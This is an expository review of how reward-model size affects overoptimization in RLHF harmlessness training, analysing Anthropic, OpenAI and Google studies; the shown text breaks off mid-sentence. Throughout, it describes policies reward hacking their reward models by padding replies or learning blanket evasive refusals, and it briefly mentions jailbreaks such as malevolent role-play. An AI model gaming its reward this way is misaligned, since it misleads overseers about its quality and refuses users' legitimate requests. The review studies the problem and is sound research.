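# Reward model size and resistance to overoptimization in harmlessness training

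## How harmlessness training uses a reward model, and how the model gets exploited

A language model trained only on internet text will continue almost any text, including a request for help with a crime. Developers turn such a model into an assistant with further training, often with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of replies, and a second network, the *reward model*, learns to predict which reply they prefer. The language model, called the *policy*, then learns to write replies that the reward model scores highly. Papers from the AI company Anthropic call the reward model a preference model. Harmlessness training is RLHF aimed at stopping harmful replies. Developers usually mix it with training for helpfulness, because a model that declined every request would do little harm but be useless.

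Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) gave an early definition of harmlessness in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*. A harmless assistant is not offensive or discriminatory, politely refuses to help with dangerous acts such as building a bomb, and takes care with sensitive advice. They added that what counts as harmful varies with people, cultures and context. This makes harmlessness hard to write down as a rule but fairly easy to recognise in an example, which is when human comparisons are most useful.

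### From one prompt to a score

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) gives the most detailed public account of the process. The researchers hired crowdworkers to "red-team" Anthropic's models, which means trying to provoke harmful replies. Suppose a worker asks for help planning a bank robbery and sees two replies, a sketch of a plan and a refusal. The worker picks the *more harmful* reply, and the conversation continues from there. (Workers on the helpfulness task picked the better reply.) The researchers chose this rule so that workers could push a model as far as possible into harmful behavior. In training, the picked reply counts as the worse of the two.

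Anthropic's core dataset held 42,000 red-teaming comparisons and 44,000 helpfulness comparisons. The labels are noisy, since Anthropic's researchers agreed with the crowdworkers only about 63% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

The reward model is itself a language model with an extra output, which gives a single number r at the end of a reply. Askell and colleagues trained theirs to minimise this loss on each pair:

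$$L = \log\left(1 + e^{\,r_{bad} - r_{good}}\right)$$

If the refusal and the robbery plan get equal scores, the loss is 0.69. If the refusal scores two points higher, the loss drops to 0.13, and if it scores two points lower, the loss is 2.13. Training adjusts the network's weights to lower the average loss. The formula uses only the difference between the two scores, so a single score means nothing by itself. Adding ten to every score would leave the loss unchanged.

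The same difference converts into a predicted probability that people will prefer reply A to reply B:

$$P(A > B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\,r(B) - r(A)}}$$

If the refusal scores 1.5 and the plan 0.5, a gap of one point, the reward model predicts that people will prefer the refusal 73% of the time. A gap of two points raises that to 88%. The loss above is the negative logarithm of the probability that this formula assigns to the choice people made. Researchers often report results on the Elo scale from chess. One point of reward-model score is worth about 174 Elo points, and a lead of 100 Elo points means winning 64% of comparisons.

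### Optimizing the policy, and measuring how far it has moved

Developers have two standard ways to use a reward model. Bai and colleagues mainly used proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm. The policy writes a reply to a prompt, the reward model scores the finished reply, and PPO changes the policy's weights to make high-scoring replies more likely, while limiting how much the policy can change in one update. The cycle repeats over hundreds of thousands of prompts.

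In *best-of-n* sampling, the policy generates n replies to the same prompt, and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. This does not change the policy's weights. The Anthropic team also used this method, mostly with n = 16, to produce better replies for crowdworkers to compare.

Both methods shift the replies a user sees away from those the starting policy would have given. The usual measure of the shift is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or *KL distance*:

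$$D_{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}\right]$$

Here π₀ is the starting policy and π is the optimized one. The distance is the average, over replies sampled from π, of the logarithm of how many times more likely each reply is under π than under π₀. Two identical policies are at distance zero. If every reply that π writes had become ten times more likely, the distance would be log 10, or about 2.3 nats (the unit for natural logarithms).

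For best-of-n there is a formula that depends on n alone:

$$D_{KL} \approx \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

If all possible replies are ranked from lowest to highest score, with u between 0 and 1 as a reply's position, then u is uniformly distributed for one random reply and has density n·uⁿ⁻¹ for the best of n. Best-of-n therefore multiplies the probability of a reply at position u by n·uⁿ⁻¹. The average logarithm of this factor is log n plus (n − 1) times the average of log u, which is −1/n for the best of n. The result is 2.77 − 0.94, or about 1.8 nats, for n = 16 and about 5.9 nats for n = 1,000. Sixty times as many samples add only about four nats, so best-of-n is an inefficient way to move far from the original distribution of replies.

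The formula is only an upper bound, though researchers long treated it as exact. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved this in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, and Mroueh (2024) lists the same expression as a bound in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*. The derivation above assumes that no two samples coincide. In the counterexample from Beirami and colleagues, a policy has two equally likely replies, one better than the other. For any n, selection can at most return the better reply every time, which is a distance of log 2, or 0.69 nats, whereas the formula gives 5.9 nats at n = 1,000.

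The bound is tight when n² times the probability of the most likely reply is far below one. Long, varied answers easily meet that condition at moderate n, but a policy that often gives the same short refusal may not. For harmlessness in particular, the formula could therefore overstate how far best-of-n has moved the policy.

KL distance is a good measure of optimization within one method, but not across methods. The OpenAI study *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) found that PPO uses far more KL distance than best-of-n for a comparable amount of optimization, so ten nats of PPO are not equivalent to ten nats of best-of-n. Part of the reason is that a policy can drift in ways that add distance without affecting the reward.

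Plots in this literature usually show reward against d, the square root of the KL distance from the starting policy. For small changes to that policy, the KL distance grows with the square of the change, while the reward grows in proportion to the change. Reward is therefore roughly linear in d, at least early in training, and Bai and colleagues saw this in all their runs.

Many developers also subtract a penalty from the reward, proportional to the policy's KL distance from its starting point, to keep the policy close to that point. In Anthropic's runs, the coefficient was 0.001 and the distance typically stayed under 100, so the penalty was usually less than 0.1 reward points. The researchers thought the penalty might be unnecessary, and it was small enough that the amount of optimization depended mostly on when they stopped training.

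### Why more optimization can make replies worse

The reward model's output, the *proxy score*, stands in for human judgment. The *true score* comes from the standard that the proxy score approximates, which may be human judges or, in cheaper experiments, a separate "gold" reward model that takes their place. *Overoptimization* means pushing the proxy score so far that the true score stalls or falls while the proxy score keeps rising. It is a form of reward hacking and an instance of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The *peak* is the highest true score and the KL distance at which it occurs.

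Reply length is the simplest example. People tend to rate longer answers higher, partly because a long answer looks thorough and is tiring to check. A reward model trained on their choices learns to do the same. The policy then earns higher scores, at first by giving fuller answers, which is fine, and later by repeating itself and adding empty phrases. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) calls exploits of writing style, and of length above all, the most common form of reward hacking in language models. This requires no intent, because PPO reinforces whatever scored well, and padding is easier to produce than insight. In harmlessness training, the equivalent of padding is the blanket refusal, which is easy to learn and scores well on red-teaming prompts.

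Removing the separate reward model doesn't prevent overoptimization. Wang and colleagues review evidence of the same decline in direct preference optimization, which trains the policy directly on the comparisons.

A proxy can go wrong through noise or through failure on unfamiliar replies, and the two have different consequences. The standard names come from Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*. *Regressional Goodhart* is the effect of noise. If the proxy equals the true score plus random error, then picking the reply with the highest proxy score picks partly for quality and partly for lucky error. The winner is worse than its score suggests. Gao and colleagues worked out how much worse when the true score and the error are independent and normally distributed:

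$$\text{expected true gain} = \text{proxy gain} \times \frac{\mathrm{Var(true)}}{\mathrm{Var(true)} + \mathrm{Var(error)}}$$

If the error variance is a third of the variance of the true score, each point gained on the proxy raises the true score by three quarters of a point. This shortfall is tolerable because more optimization always raises the true score.

This depends on very large errors being rare. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) proved that the outcome depends on the tail of the error distribution, meaning how often very large errors occur. They distinguish a weak form of the law, in which optimizing too far is useless, from a strong form, in which it does harm. Harm is more likely when the error distribution has a long tail.

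*Extremal Goodhart* is failure outside the range where the proxy was learned. Suppose the training comparisons contain only replies of 50 to 300 words, and longer replies are better within that range. The reward model has no training data on 2,000-word replies, and if it extends the trend, the policy will learn to write replies that long. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the distinction to the one between interpolation and extrapolation, and adds that extremal failures are harder to anticipate because behaviour can change sharply as optimization increases.

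Bai and colleagues give an example of reward models failing on unfamiliar text. They compared two replies to a question about how US presidential elections work. One admits to not knowing, and the other gives a fluent explanation with errors in it. Their reward models scored the fluent one much higher. The team suspected that this happened because researchers had written both replies by hand, while the reward models had trained only on replies written by language models.

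Gao and colleagues saw true scores rise and then fall, a pattern that well-behaved noise cannot produce, and they expected extremal failure to be the main cause. They set aside adversarial failure, in which a policy actively manipulates its reward model, because their policies weren't capable enough to do this.

Manheim and Garrabrant trace some extremal failures to a proxy that is too simple for the relation it approximates. For example, a straight line fitted to a slight curve is accurate near the fitted points but becomes inaccurate far from them. A larger reward model might help because it can represent a more complicated relation. The expected improvement is modest, though, because there is no data to fit the extra parameters where people have supplied no comparisons.

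### Where a gain in harmlessness could come from

When a developer reports that larger models are more harmless after training, any or all of the policy, the reward model and the evaluator used to judge the results may be larger. Some experiments tie the reward model's size to the policy's. A better evaluator can change the measured result even if the policy behaves the same way. If the evaluator shares the reward model's faults, the evaluation will miss the policy's exploitation of them.

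Changes in the policy and the reward model can raise the true score by different routes:

- The *starting level* is the true score of the policy before any optimization against the reward model. A larger policy may simply begin better.
- The *same-distance gain* is the extra true score that a better reward model yields when the policy moves exactly as far as before. The reward model pushes in a better direction, and each nat buys more.
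- The *extra-distance gain* is the further true score available because a better reward model moves the peak outward, so that training can profitably continue to the new peak.

The same-distance gain could account for most of the improvement from larger reward models, because a reward model that breaks down later is probably also more accurate before that point. A popular explanation of the trend is that larger reward models are harder to hack, so developers can optimize against them for longer and end up with safer models. Read strictly, that explanation credits only the extra-distance gain, and evidence that larger reward models are exploited less isn't enough to establish it.

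What a developer should do depends on which explanation is right. If a larger reward model helps only by letting the policy train for a greater distance, a developer who stops at the old point gains nothing. If it gives better guidance at the same distance, the developer gets the full benefit without training further. If the policy's starting level explains the trend, the larger reward model was the wrong investment. Distinguishing these explanations requires an experiment that holds the policy and the evaluator fixed, varies the reward model, and records the true score throughout training instead of only at the end.

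## The harmlessness gains that need explaining

Two Anthropic studies from 2022 measured how the harmlessness of RLHF models changes with model size. Neither measurement came from an experiment that varied only the reward model, so what the results can explain depends on how the researchers trained each policy and when they stopped training.

### Attacks on models of three sizes

Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, built assistants with 2.7, 13 and 52 billion parameters, in four versions at each size:

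- The plain model saw one example conversation before the user's first message.
- The prompted model saw 14 examples of helpful, honest and harmless conversation.
- The best-of-16 model (the researchers call this rejection sampling) wrote 16 replies with the prompted model and kept the two that a reward model ranked least harmful.
- The RLHF model started as the prompted model and then trained against a reward model.

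A group of 324 US crowdworkers made 38,961 attempts to get harmful replies out of these assistants. The researchers assigned workers to models at random and did not tell them which model they were talking to. Most conversations lasted one to four turns.

The researchers measured success in two ways. Workers rated their own success from 0 to 4 at the end of each conversation. A reward model also scored every reply for harmlessness, and the researchers kept the lowest score in each conversation, so a single harmful reply gave the whole conversation a low score.

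| Version | Attacks at 2.7B | Attacks at 13B | Attacks at 52B | Harmlessness score as size grows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 1,151 | 2,587 | 1,414 | Flat |
| Prompted | 2,044 | 2,174 | 17,739 | Flat |
| Best-of-16 | 1,445 | 1,263 | 1,273 | Flat |
| RLHF | 2,498 | 2,292 | 3,081 | Rises |

The main finding, that RLHF models get harder to red-team as they grow, comes only from the second measure. The workers' ratings showed no clear trend with model size.

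Those ratings are noisy. When three reviewers re-rated a sample of 1,000 conversations with the 52-billion-parameter models, agreement among them and the original worker was 0.32, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. That much noise could hide a modest trend, but probably not a large one, given more than 2,000 attacks on the RLHF model at each size.

The harmlessness score has a different problem, because it comes from the same kind of network that the RLHF policies were trained against. Ganguli and colleagues say they expected RLHF models to do well on it by design, but they do not give the size of the scoring network. If a single 52-billion-parameter reward model scored every policy, the largest policy was evaluated by the same model used to train it, and any errors it had learned to exploit in that model would also raise its evaluation score. The smaller policies had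 trained against other networks, so the errors they had learned to exploit were less likely to carry over. That alone could make scores rise with policy size, even if the policies were equally harmless. If each size had its own scorer, the scores would not be comparable without an adjustment.

The three flat lines are informative too. RLHF started from the prompted models, and by this measure those were no more harmless at 52 billion parameters than at 2.7 billion. A better starting level therefore does not explain the RLHF trend in this study. (A larger policy might still learn more from the same training, which is a separate advantage.)

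Best-of-16 used reward models of the same three sizes as RLHF, but it moves the policy by less than two nats. Over that short distance, a reward model 19 times larger brought no visible gain. Best-of-16 scored better than RLHF at the two smaller sizes, and RLHF caught up only at 52 billion parameters.

This is roughly the pattern that overoptimization would produce. With a small reward model, a little optimization gives a better result than a lot, while a large reward model still works under heavier optimization. This is the study's most suggestive evidence for the reward-model explanation, but a more mundane explanation is also possible. Best-of-16 uses the reward model to choose among responses to the actual attack, whereas an RLHF policy has to generalise from its training prompts, and small policies may just be worse at that. The best-of-16 models also tended to be harmless by being evasive,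 which is an easy way for a model of any size to score well.

### Elo scores from human judges

Bai and colleagues used people as judges, which avoids scoring a model with the same reward model that trained it. Crowdworkers talked to two models at once and chose between their replies at each turn. The researchers converted the win rates into separate Elo scores for helpfulness and harmlessness and plotted them against model size.

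The plot compares RLHF policies with the policies they started from. The starting policies had gone through *context distillation*, a short round of training in which a model of any size learns to imitate a 52-billion-parameter model prompted with example conversations. The results were published as a graph without a table of values, so they show the direction of the differences better than their magnitude. Scores rise with model size, but RLHF matters more. The team wrote that it improved both qualities "by a huge margin" compared with simply scaling models up. Even policies more than fifty times smaller than the largest one improved.

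Bai and colleagues also describe the RLHF line and the starting line as roughly parallel. This is awkward for the reward-model explanation, because if the lines are parallel, the starting level accounts for the trend. Suppose a large starting policy leads a small one by 100 Elo points and training adds 200 points to each. The large policy still leads by 100 points afterwards, all of which it had before any reward model was involved.

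Ganguli and colleagues found that the starting policies stay flat as size increases and the gain from RLHF grows, while Bai and colleagues found that the gain stays about the same. This difference is odd, since both papers come from the same company and describe largely the same models. It may partly be because the remark about parallel lines describes the whole graph, not harmlessness in particular. The measures also differ, and a worker comparing two replies side by side may notice differences in quality that a worst-reply score doesn't capture.

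### One shared reward model, or one for each size

A developer who trains policies of several sizes can score them all with one large reward model or score each with a reward model of the policy's own size. In the second case, a trend across policy sizes could also be due to the change in reward model size.

With a shared reward model, reward model size cannot explain why some policies come out more harmless than others. The difference must come from the policies themselves or from how well the shared model scores each policy's outputs. With matched reward models, policy size and reward model size increase together, so either might explain the trend, and the data contain no comparison that could separate them.

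Ganguli and colleagues used a reward model the same size as the policy for both RLHF and best-of-16. They call the choice arbitrary and mention that one could pair a 2.7-billion-parameter policy with a 52-billion-parameter reward model, but they did not run that comparison. If the large reward model had made the small policy as hard to red-team as the large one, the reward model would have been the cause of the large policy's advantage, and if it had made no difference, the cause would have been the policy itself.

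Bai and colleagues do not say in their main text or RLHF appendix which reward model trained the policies in their Elo graph. Ganguli and colleagues write that they used the same models as the earlier paper, and they trained each policy against a reward model of its own size. But when Bai and colleagues explain why the lines in the graph are parallel, they rely on a pattern they saw when all policies trained against the same reward model. That explanation fits a shared reward model better. They could have used either arrangement, since they ran both in their split-data test of robustness. Until someone settles the point, the Elo graph can't count as evidence about reward model size.

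Under either arrangement, the largest policies keep another advantage. Almost all the comparisons used to train these reward models came from conversations with 52-billion-parameter models, so reward models of every size were trained on text that resembled the largest policy's output more than the smaller policies'. Bai and colleagues expected this to make RLHF harder for small models. The mismatch could create a trend with size even if large and small reward models were equally accurate. A fair test would collect equal numbers of comparisons from policies of every size.

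### When training stopped

The reward-model explanation also assumes that training runs long enough to reach the later peak.

An invented example shows how much the stopping rule matters. Suppose that training against a small reward model changes the true score by d − d²/16, and training against a large one changes it by d − d²/24, where d is again the square root of the KL distance. Both curves start with the same slope, but the gain peaks at 4 with the small reward model, when d = 8, and at 6 with the large one, when d = 12.

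| Stopping rule | Gain with small reward model | Gain with large reward model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both stop at d = 6 | 3.75 | 4.5 | 0.75 |
| Each stops at its own peak | 4 | 6 | 2 |
| Both stop at d = 12 | 3 | 6 | 3 |

Under the first rule, neither run reaches its peak, and the whole difference is a same-distance gain. Under the second, the difference is 2. The large reward model already gives 5.33 at d = 8, so 1.33 of that difference is same-distance gain and 0.67 comes from training on to the later peak. The third rule produces the largest difference, but one point of it comes from the small reward model's policy getting worse after its peak, which a developer could have avoided by stopping in time.

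The same two reward models thus look slightly different or very different depending on when training stops, which has nothing to do with their quality. Neither team reports when it stopped training the RLHF policies in these two comparisons, or how far each policy had moved by then. Training every policy on the same number of samples would not solve this problem, since policies of different sizes can still move different distances.

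At Anthropic, Bai and colleagues had about 506,000 prompts available, including 369,000 written by a language model. They found small models harder to keep stable and cut some runs short for that reason. In PPO, a developer can reuse each batch of replies several times before generating new ones, and more reuse generally made their training steadier. They used each batch four times for their final models but only once for what they call the RLHF scan, presumably the runs across model sizes. If instability ended the small runs early or degraded them, the larger policies would look better for reasons unrelated to reward hacking.

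This matters most for the claim that larger reward models help by letting developers train for longer. To support that claim, a study would need to show that the larger policies trained further and that the extra training made them more harmless, which neither paper reports. With best-of-16, the only case where the amount of optimization was nearly the same at every size, harmlessness did not rise with size.

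### A newer measurement with one recipe

These results come from an early generation of assistants. The crowdworkers wrote their attacks by hand between November 2021 and June 2022. Even then, Ganguli and colleagues knew of successful attacks that were not in their published dataset, such as asking the RLHF model to play a malevolent character.

Not all later work on size and safety agrees with these findings. The preprint *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) compares the red-teaming result with studies that found no link between size and resistance to jailbreaks in models from 7 to 70 billion parameters. One kind of attack, which fills the prompt with examples of bad behavior, took fewer examples to succeed against larger models.

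Canale also ran a small preregistered study that comes closer to a controlled comparison. It applied one recipe to Qwen2.5, a family of openly available models, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, and measured the effort needed to bring a given fault below a fixed limit. The effort follows the formula

$$B(N) = a N^{\alpha}$$

where N is the number of parameters and a is a constant. If α is below 1, the effort grows more slowly than the model does. For risky dispositions that a model states when asked, α was 0.48, so a model ten times larger needed about three times the compute to correct. For false answers it was −0.05, or practically no growth. Sycophancy came out at 0.89, too close to 1 for Canale to call. The advantage of size also weakened among the larger models, where the local slopes for both dispositions and false answers rose toward 1.

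These faults do not include harmful behavior under attack. The study used two-choice questions and low-rank fine-tuning, which trains only a small set of added weights, and it did not compare reward models of different sizes. However, its results show that differences in starting levels can be mistaken for easier correction. When Canale replaced the fixed limit for false answers with one relative to each model's initial error rate, the advantage of the larger models shrank sharply, because much of it came from their lower initial error rates.

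## Anthropic's split-data test, 13 million to 52 billion parameters

The most direct way to detect when a policy begins to exploit its reward model is to have people compare copies of the policy saved during training. This is slow and expensive, so Bai and colleagues mostly used a substitute. They split their comparison data in half and trained a separate reward model on each half. They then trained the policy against one, the *train* reward model, and used the other, the *test* reward model, only to score the policy's replies. Both scores should rise if the policy is improving, but only the train score should rise if the policy is exploiting a quirk of the train reward model.

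The data included about 96,000 helpfulness comparisons and 44,000 red-teaming comparisons, so each half of the split had roughly 70,000. Policies and reward models came in seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, each about four times larger than the last. The team ran two series of experiments. In the *shared* series, every policy trained against the same 52-billion-parameter reward model. In the *matched* series, each policy trained against a reward model of its own size. Test reward models of all seven sizes scored all seven policies throughout training, giving 49 evaluations per series.

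The researchers capped replies at 32 tokens, or about 25 words, compared with 128 tokens in their other RLHF runs. PPO used each batch of replies twice. Only differences between scores from the same reward model are meaningful, so to compare scores across reward models, the researchers subtracted from each model's scores its average on several thousand held-out samples.

### When the two scores separate

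In every run, the train and test scores stayed close at first and then diverged, with the test score lower. In the team's main example, they began to diverge after about 150,000 training samples. Bai and colleagues concluded that RLHF gradually becomes less robust as scores rise.

Ordinary noise in the reward model can open a gap between the scores while the policy is still improving, so a gap alone does not show overoptimization. The train score stopped being a reliable measure of progress at the 150,000-sample mark, which may be well before the policy's performance peaked. The mark is also a count of samples, and two policies can change by different amounts over the same number of samples.

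The gap's late start hints that the policy had begun to produce replies that its reward model scores unreliably. Simple noise would make the shortfall grow in proportion to the score from the beginning. Another result in the paper also fits this explanation. Reward models were less accurate at choosing between two replies when both had high scores, and RLHF pushes the policy towards such replies. The team noted that good replies are harder to tell apart, that the training data contain few of them, and that two high-scoring replies will usually have similar scores anyway.

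### What the two series can separate

| Comparison | What differs | What it can test |
|---|---|---|
| Policies within the shared series | Policy size | Whether larger policies start higher or gain more |
| Policies within the matched series | Policy size and reward model size | Neither size on its own |
| The same policy in both series | Reward model size | Whether a larger reward model helps |

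The comparison in the last row is the closest thing in the Anthropic papers to a controlled experiment on reward model size. One copy of the 13-million-parameter policy trained against a 52-billion-parameter reward model, and another copy trained against a 13-million-parameter one. Both copies began from the same context-distilled model, so a difference in starting level cannot explain a difference in their results. Six of the seven policy sizes provide such a pair. (At 52 billion parameters the two series use the same reward model size.)

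The larger reward model did better. According to Bai and colleagues, training against the smaller matched reward models "eventually results in poor performance" as judged by the 52-billion-parameter test model. The word "eventually" suggests that the small reward models gave useful guidance only at first.

The test is evidence that reward model size matters, but it doesn't show how much of the benefit comes from better results at the same KL distance and how much comes from optimizing further before results peak. Separating the two would require comparing the two curves at equal KL distances and locating both peaks. The researchers published the curves as graphs, without a table of values or an estimate of either peak. Instability also cut some runs short, which makes the comparison harder.

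### Why score rises with the square root of KL distance

In all of Anthropic's runs, the score rose roughly linearly with d, the square root of the KL distance. In the shared series, the lines for different policy sizes were also roughly parallel.

A short derivation shows where the straight line comes from. Write the new policy as a small change to the starting policy:

$$\pi(y) = \pi_0(y)\,\bigl(1 + \varepsilon\, g(y)\bigr)$$

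The function g is positive for replies that become more likely and negative for replies that become less likely, and ε is the size of the change. Probabilities must still add up to one, so g averages zero over the starting policy's replies. For small ε, this gives

$$D_{KL} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\varepsilon^2\, \mathrm{Var}(g), \qquad \Delta r = \varepsilon\, \mathrm{Cov}(g, r)$$

The KL distance has no term proportional to ε because the increases and decreases in probability cancel. The reward does have one. Bai and colleagues point out that nobody had optimized the starting policy for this reward, so there is no reason for it to sit at a maximum where small changes would have no effect. Eliminating ε gives

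$$\Delta r \approx \sqrt{2}\;\sigma_r\,\rho\; d$$

Here σᵣ is the standard deviation of the reward model's scores over the starting policy's replies, and ρ is the correlation between g and those scores. If σᵣ is one point and training moves the policy in the best possible direction (ρ = 1), moving to d = 1 raises the score by 1.4 points. If much of the movement is unrelated to the score and ρ is only 0.5, the gain is 0.7 points.

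The same formula works for the true score, using that score's standard deviation and correlation with g. If training follows the proxy perfectly, that correlation equals the one between proxy and true scores on the starting policy's replies. Suppose the true score has a standard deviation of one point, and a larger reward model raises the correlation from 0.6 to 0.8. The true gain at d = 1 then rises from 0.85 to 1.13 points. In this simplest form, the same-distance gain depends on how accurate the reward model is on ordinary replies, not on how accurate it stays under heavy optimization.

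Bai and colleagues took their long straight lines as a sign that most of RLHF training stays within the range of small changes, but a straight line is also compatible with a policy that has changed a great deal. If the starting policy's scores follow a normal distribution, the best achievable policy gains exactly √2·σᵣ·d at every distance d, however large.

The team also guessed that the line might be an upper limit on the reward a policy can reach at a given distance. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* later proved a version of this. If the starting policy's scores have tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution, no training method can gain more than √(2σ²·KL), where σ measures the width of the tails. For normally distributed scores, this limit is the line above with ρ = 1. The condition on the tails is restrictive because most reward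 models have no built-in ceiling on their scores.

Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, removed that condition. They studied the policy that best trades reward against a KL penalty of strength λ, and found that its gain is exactly

$$\Delta r = \lambda\,\bigl[D_{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0) + D_{KL}(\pi_0\,\|\,\pi)\bigr]$$

This result agrees with the square-root law for small changes, and at every distance when scores are normally distributed. The law can fail when a policy has moved far and the scores are not close to normal, but the Apple researchers overstate their result when they present it as disproving the law.

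Their experiments cast more doubt on the idea that PPO uses its KL distance well. In one, they trained a 7-billion-parameter policy to answer harmful prompts safely, using a reward model of the same size. Even after an extensive search for good settings, PPO stayed well below the theoretical limit at every distance measured, while best-of-n came close to it. In the formula above, this means PPO has a low ρ. The experiment measured gains on the reward being optimized, so it shows how efficiently each method raises that reward, but not whether the replies became safer by an independent standard.

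OpenAI's results were slightly less linear than Anthropic's. Gao and colleagues also saw proxy scores rise roughly linearly with d, but the curve bent near the start, and a straight line predicted later scores poorly.

The lines are also parallel across policy sizes, which the derivation does not guarantee. This requires σᵣ·ρ to be about the same for small and large policies. If it is, a developer could predict a large policy's result by training a small policy and adding its gain to the large policy's starting score. In the shared series, most of the difference between policies comes from their starting levels, at least while their lines stay straight.

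### Telling policies apart versus resisting exploitation

The appendix on these experiments gives a different argument for the claim that larger reward models are more robust. Bai and colleagues took the policies after 200,000 training samples and plotted their test scores against policy size, with a separate line for each test reward model. The lines were steeper for larger test reward models, which means those models gave large policies a wider lead over small ones. The team concluded that larger reward models distinguish better between policies, and restated this as "larger preference models are more robust."

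The restatement does not follow, because the policies in this plot had never trained against the test reward models and so could not have learned their weaknesses. A reward model could sharply separate good policies from mediocre ones and still have a flaw that PPO would exploit within a few thousand updates. To measure resistance to exploitation, the researchers would need to vary the size of the *train* reward model, keep the policy fixed, and see how the gap between train and test scores grows with distance.

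The steepness of a line also depends on how widely a reward model spreads its scores. Subtracting an average corrects for scores that are all too high, but not for exaggerated differences between them. Doubling every score would double the slope without changing the order of any two replies. Gao and colleagues rescaled their reward models' scores to correct for this, whereas Bai and colleagues describe only the subtraction. If the test models were all well calibrated, meaning that the differences between their scores correctly predicted how often people preferred one reply to another, a wider spread would reflect a better ability to tell better replies from worse ones. Bai and colleagues found that reward models trained on helpfulness alone were well calibrated and that those trained on the mixture were slightly under-confident.

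By 200,000 samples, training had already passed the point where train and test scores diverged in the main example. If the small reward models became unreliable earlier, some of the low scores in the matched series may reflect a decline after scores had peaked.

Still, a reward model that can tell good policies from worse ones is useful in training. If it separates replies more accurately, its scores correlate better with the true score, and it gives the policy a better direction from the first update. The steeper lines therefore support a gain at the same distance from the initial policy more than they support the claim that large reward models are hard to exploit.

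### Errors that both halves share

Bai and colleagues warned that their split-data results were not conclusive, because the train and test reward models might fail in the same ways. To see why this matters, divide each reward model's score into a true part h, an error s that both models share, and an error e that belongs to one of them:

$$r_{train} = h + s + e_{train}, \qquad r_{test} = h + s + e_{test}$$

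Suppose training raises the train score by 3 points, of which 1.5 are real improvement, 1 is error shared with the test model and 0.5 is the train model's own error. If the test model's own error stays at zero on average, the test score rises by 2.5 points. The gap between the two scores is then 0.5 points, but the train score overstates the real improvement by 1.5 points, because the gap excludes the error that both models share.

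Both halves of the data used the same crowdworkers and instructions, and 52-billion-parameter models wrote most of the replies. Each test reward model also presumably started from the same pretrained language model as the train reward model of its size. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) argued that Anthropic's split might understate reward hacking because of this shared pretraining, and measured how much pretraining matters.

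The Google team pretrained five copies of a language model at each of three sizes, 220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters. The copies differed only in their random seed, which set the initial weights and the sample of training text. The researchers then fine-tuned each copy five times, producing 25 reward models per task at each size. On ordinary held-out data, reward models of the same size were almost equally accurate. On the task that used Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons, for example, the 3-billion-parameter models averaged 69.2% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.6 points.

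The reward models diverged once the researchers used them for optimization. In best-of-n sampling, each reward model scored its own selections highest. Reward models trained from the same pretrained copy rated those selections fairly well, but those from other copies rated them significantly lower. Two reward models from different copies disagreed on the best of 16 replies more than half the time. The researchers would have missed much of this disagreement if they had tested with a reward model built on the same pretrained copy.

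Eisenstein and colleagues found that the difference between same-copy and other-copy ratings persisted in larger models. This counts against the strongest form of the claim that larger reward models better resist overoptimization. However, their largest model was one-seventeenth the size of Anthropic's, and their tasks covered helpfulness and summarisation rather than harmlessness.

Even separately pretrained reward models share errors if they learn from the same preferences. In the Google experiments, policies trained for helpfulness overused formulaic answer formats, and combining several reward models did not prevent it. According to *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026), a shared error is harmless if it adds the same amount to every reply to a prompt, because the choice of reply stays the same. But if all the reward models overrate a particular kind of reply, averaging does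 not remove the error, and a policy can exploit it. Monteiro Paes and colleagues proved that averaging more reward models brings the result closer to the ideal, but their proof assumes that the models' errors average out to zero.

Shared errors also bias the comparison between Anthropic's two series. A 52-billion-parameter test model scored policies trained against another 52-billion-parameter reward model, probably built on the same pretrained network, as well as policies trained against much smaller reward models. Errors common to the two large networks would raise scores in the shared series but leave most of the matched series unaffected. This could explain part of the large reward model's apparent advantage, much as the scoring network in Anthropic's red-teaming study may have favoured the largest policy. Human judges, or a large test model with separate pretraining, would have made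 the comparison fairer.

### Short replies, unfamiliar text and mixed goals

Bai and colleagues thought their smaller runs were unstable because the reward models had been trained on so little text written by small policies. This mismatch affects both series, so it does not automatically favour either. But a small reward model may generalise worse to unfamiliar text than a large one, which could explain some of the poor matched results. The large reward model's advantage would then be better generalisation to a small policy's clumsy writing, which is a different kind of robustness from resistance to prolonged optimization. Experiments that train large policies against small reward models would help to distinguish the two kinds, but neither series includes any.

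The 32-token cap removes most of the opportunity to earn a higher score by padding. It also leaves enough room for a refusal but too little for a full answer to many requests. So there is little reason to expect the 150,000-sample mark to carry over to training with long replies.

The split-data results do not separate harmlessness from helpfulness. Red-teaming supplied a little under a third of the comparisons used to train the reward models, and the reported scores cover the whole mixture, so the divergence could have come mainly from one kind of prompt. An earlier run by the same team gives some reason to suspect the harmlessness prompts, because the policy's harmlessness score in that run had reached the upper tail of the training data while its helpfulness score could still rise. The test therefore supports a claim about reward models for general assistants, and only indirectly one about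 harmlessness.

### The check against crowdworkers

The team did run the more expensive test on its final 52-billion-parameter policy, whose reward model was also trained on new comparisons collected with newer policies. Crowdworkers compared snapshots of the policy from different stages of training, and the researchers checked the resulting Elo scores against the reward model's predictions. The crowdworkers' comparisons showed that the policy improved significantly during training, but by much less than predicted.

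Bai and colleagues considered three reasons for the shortfall:

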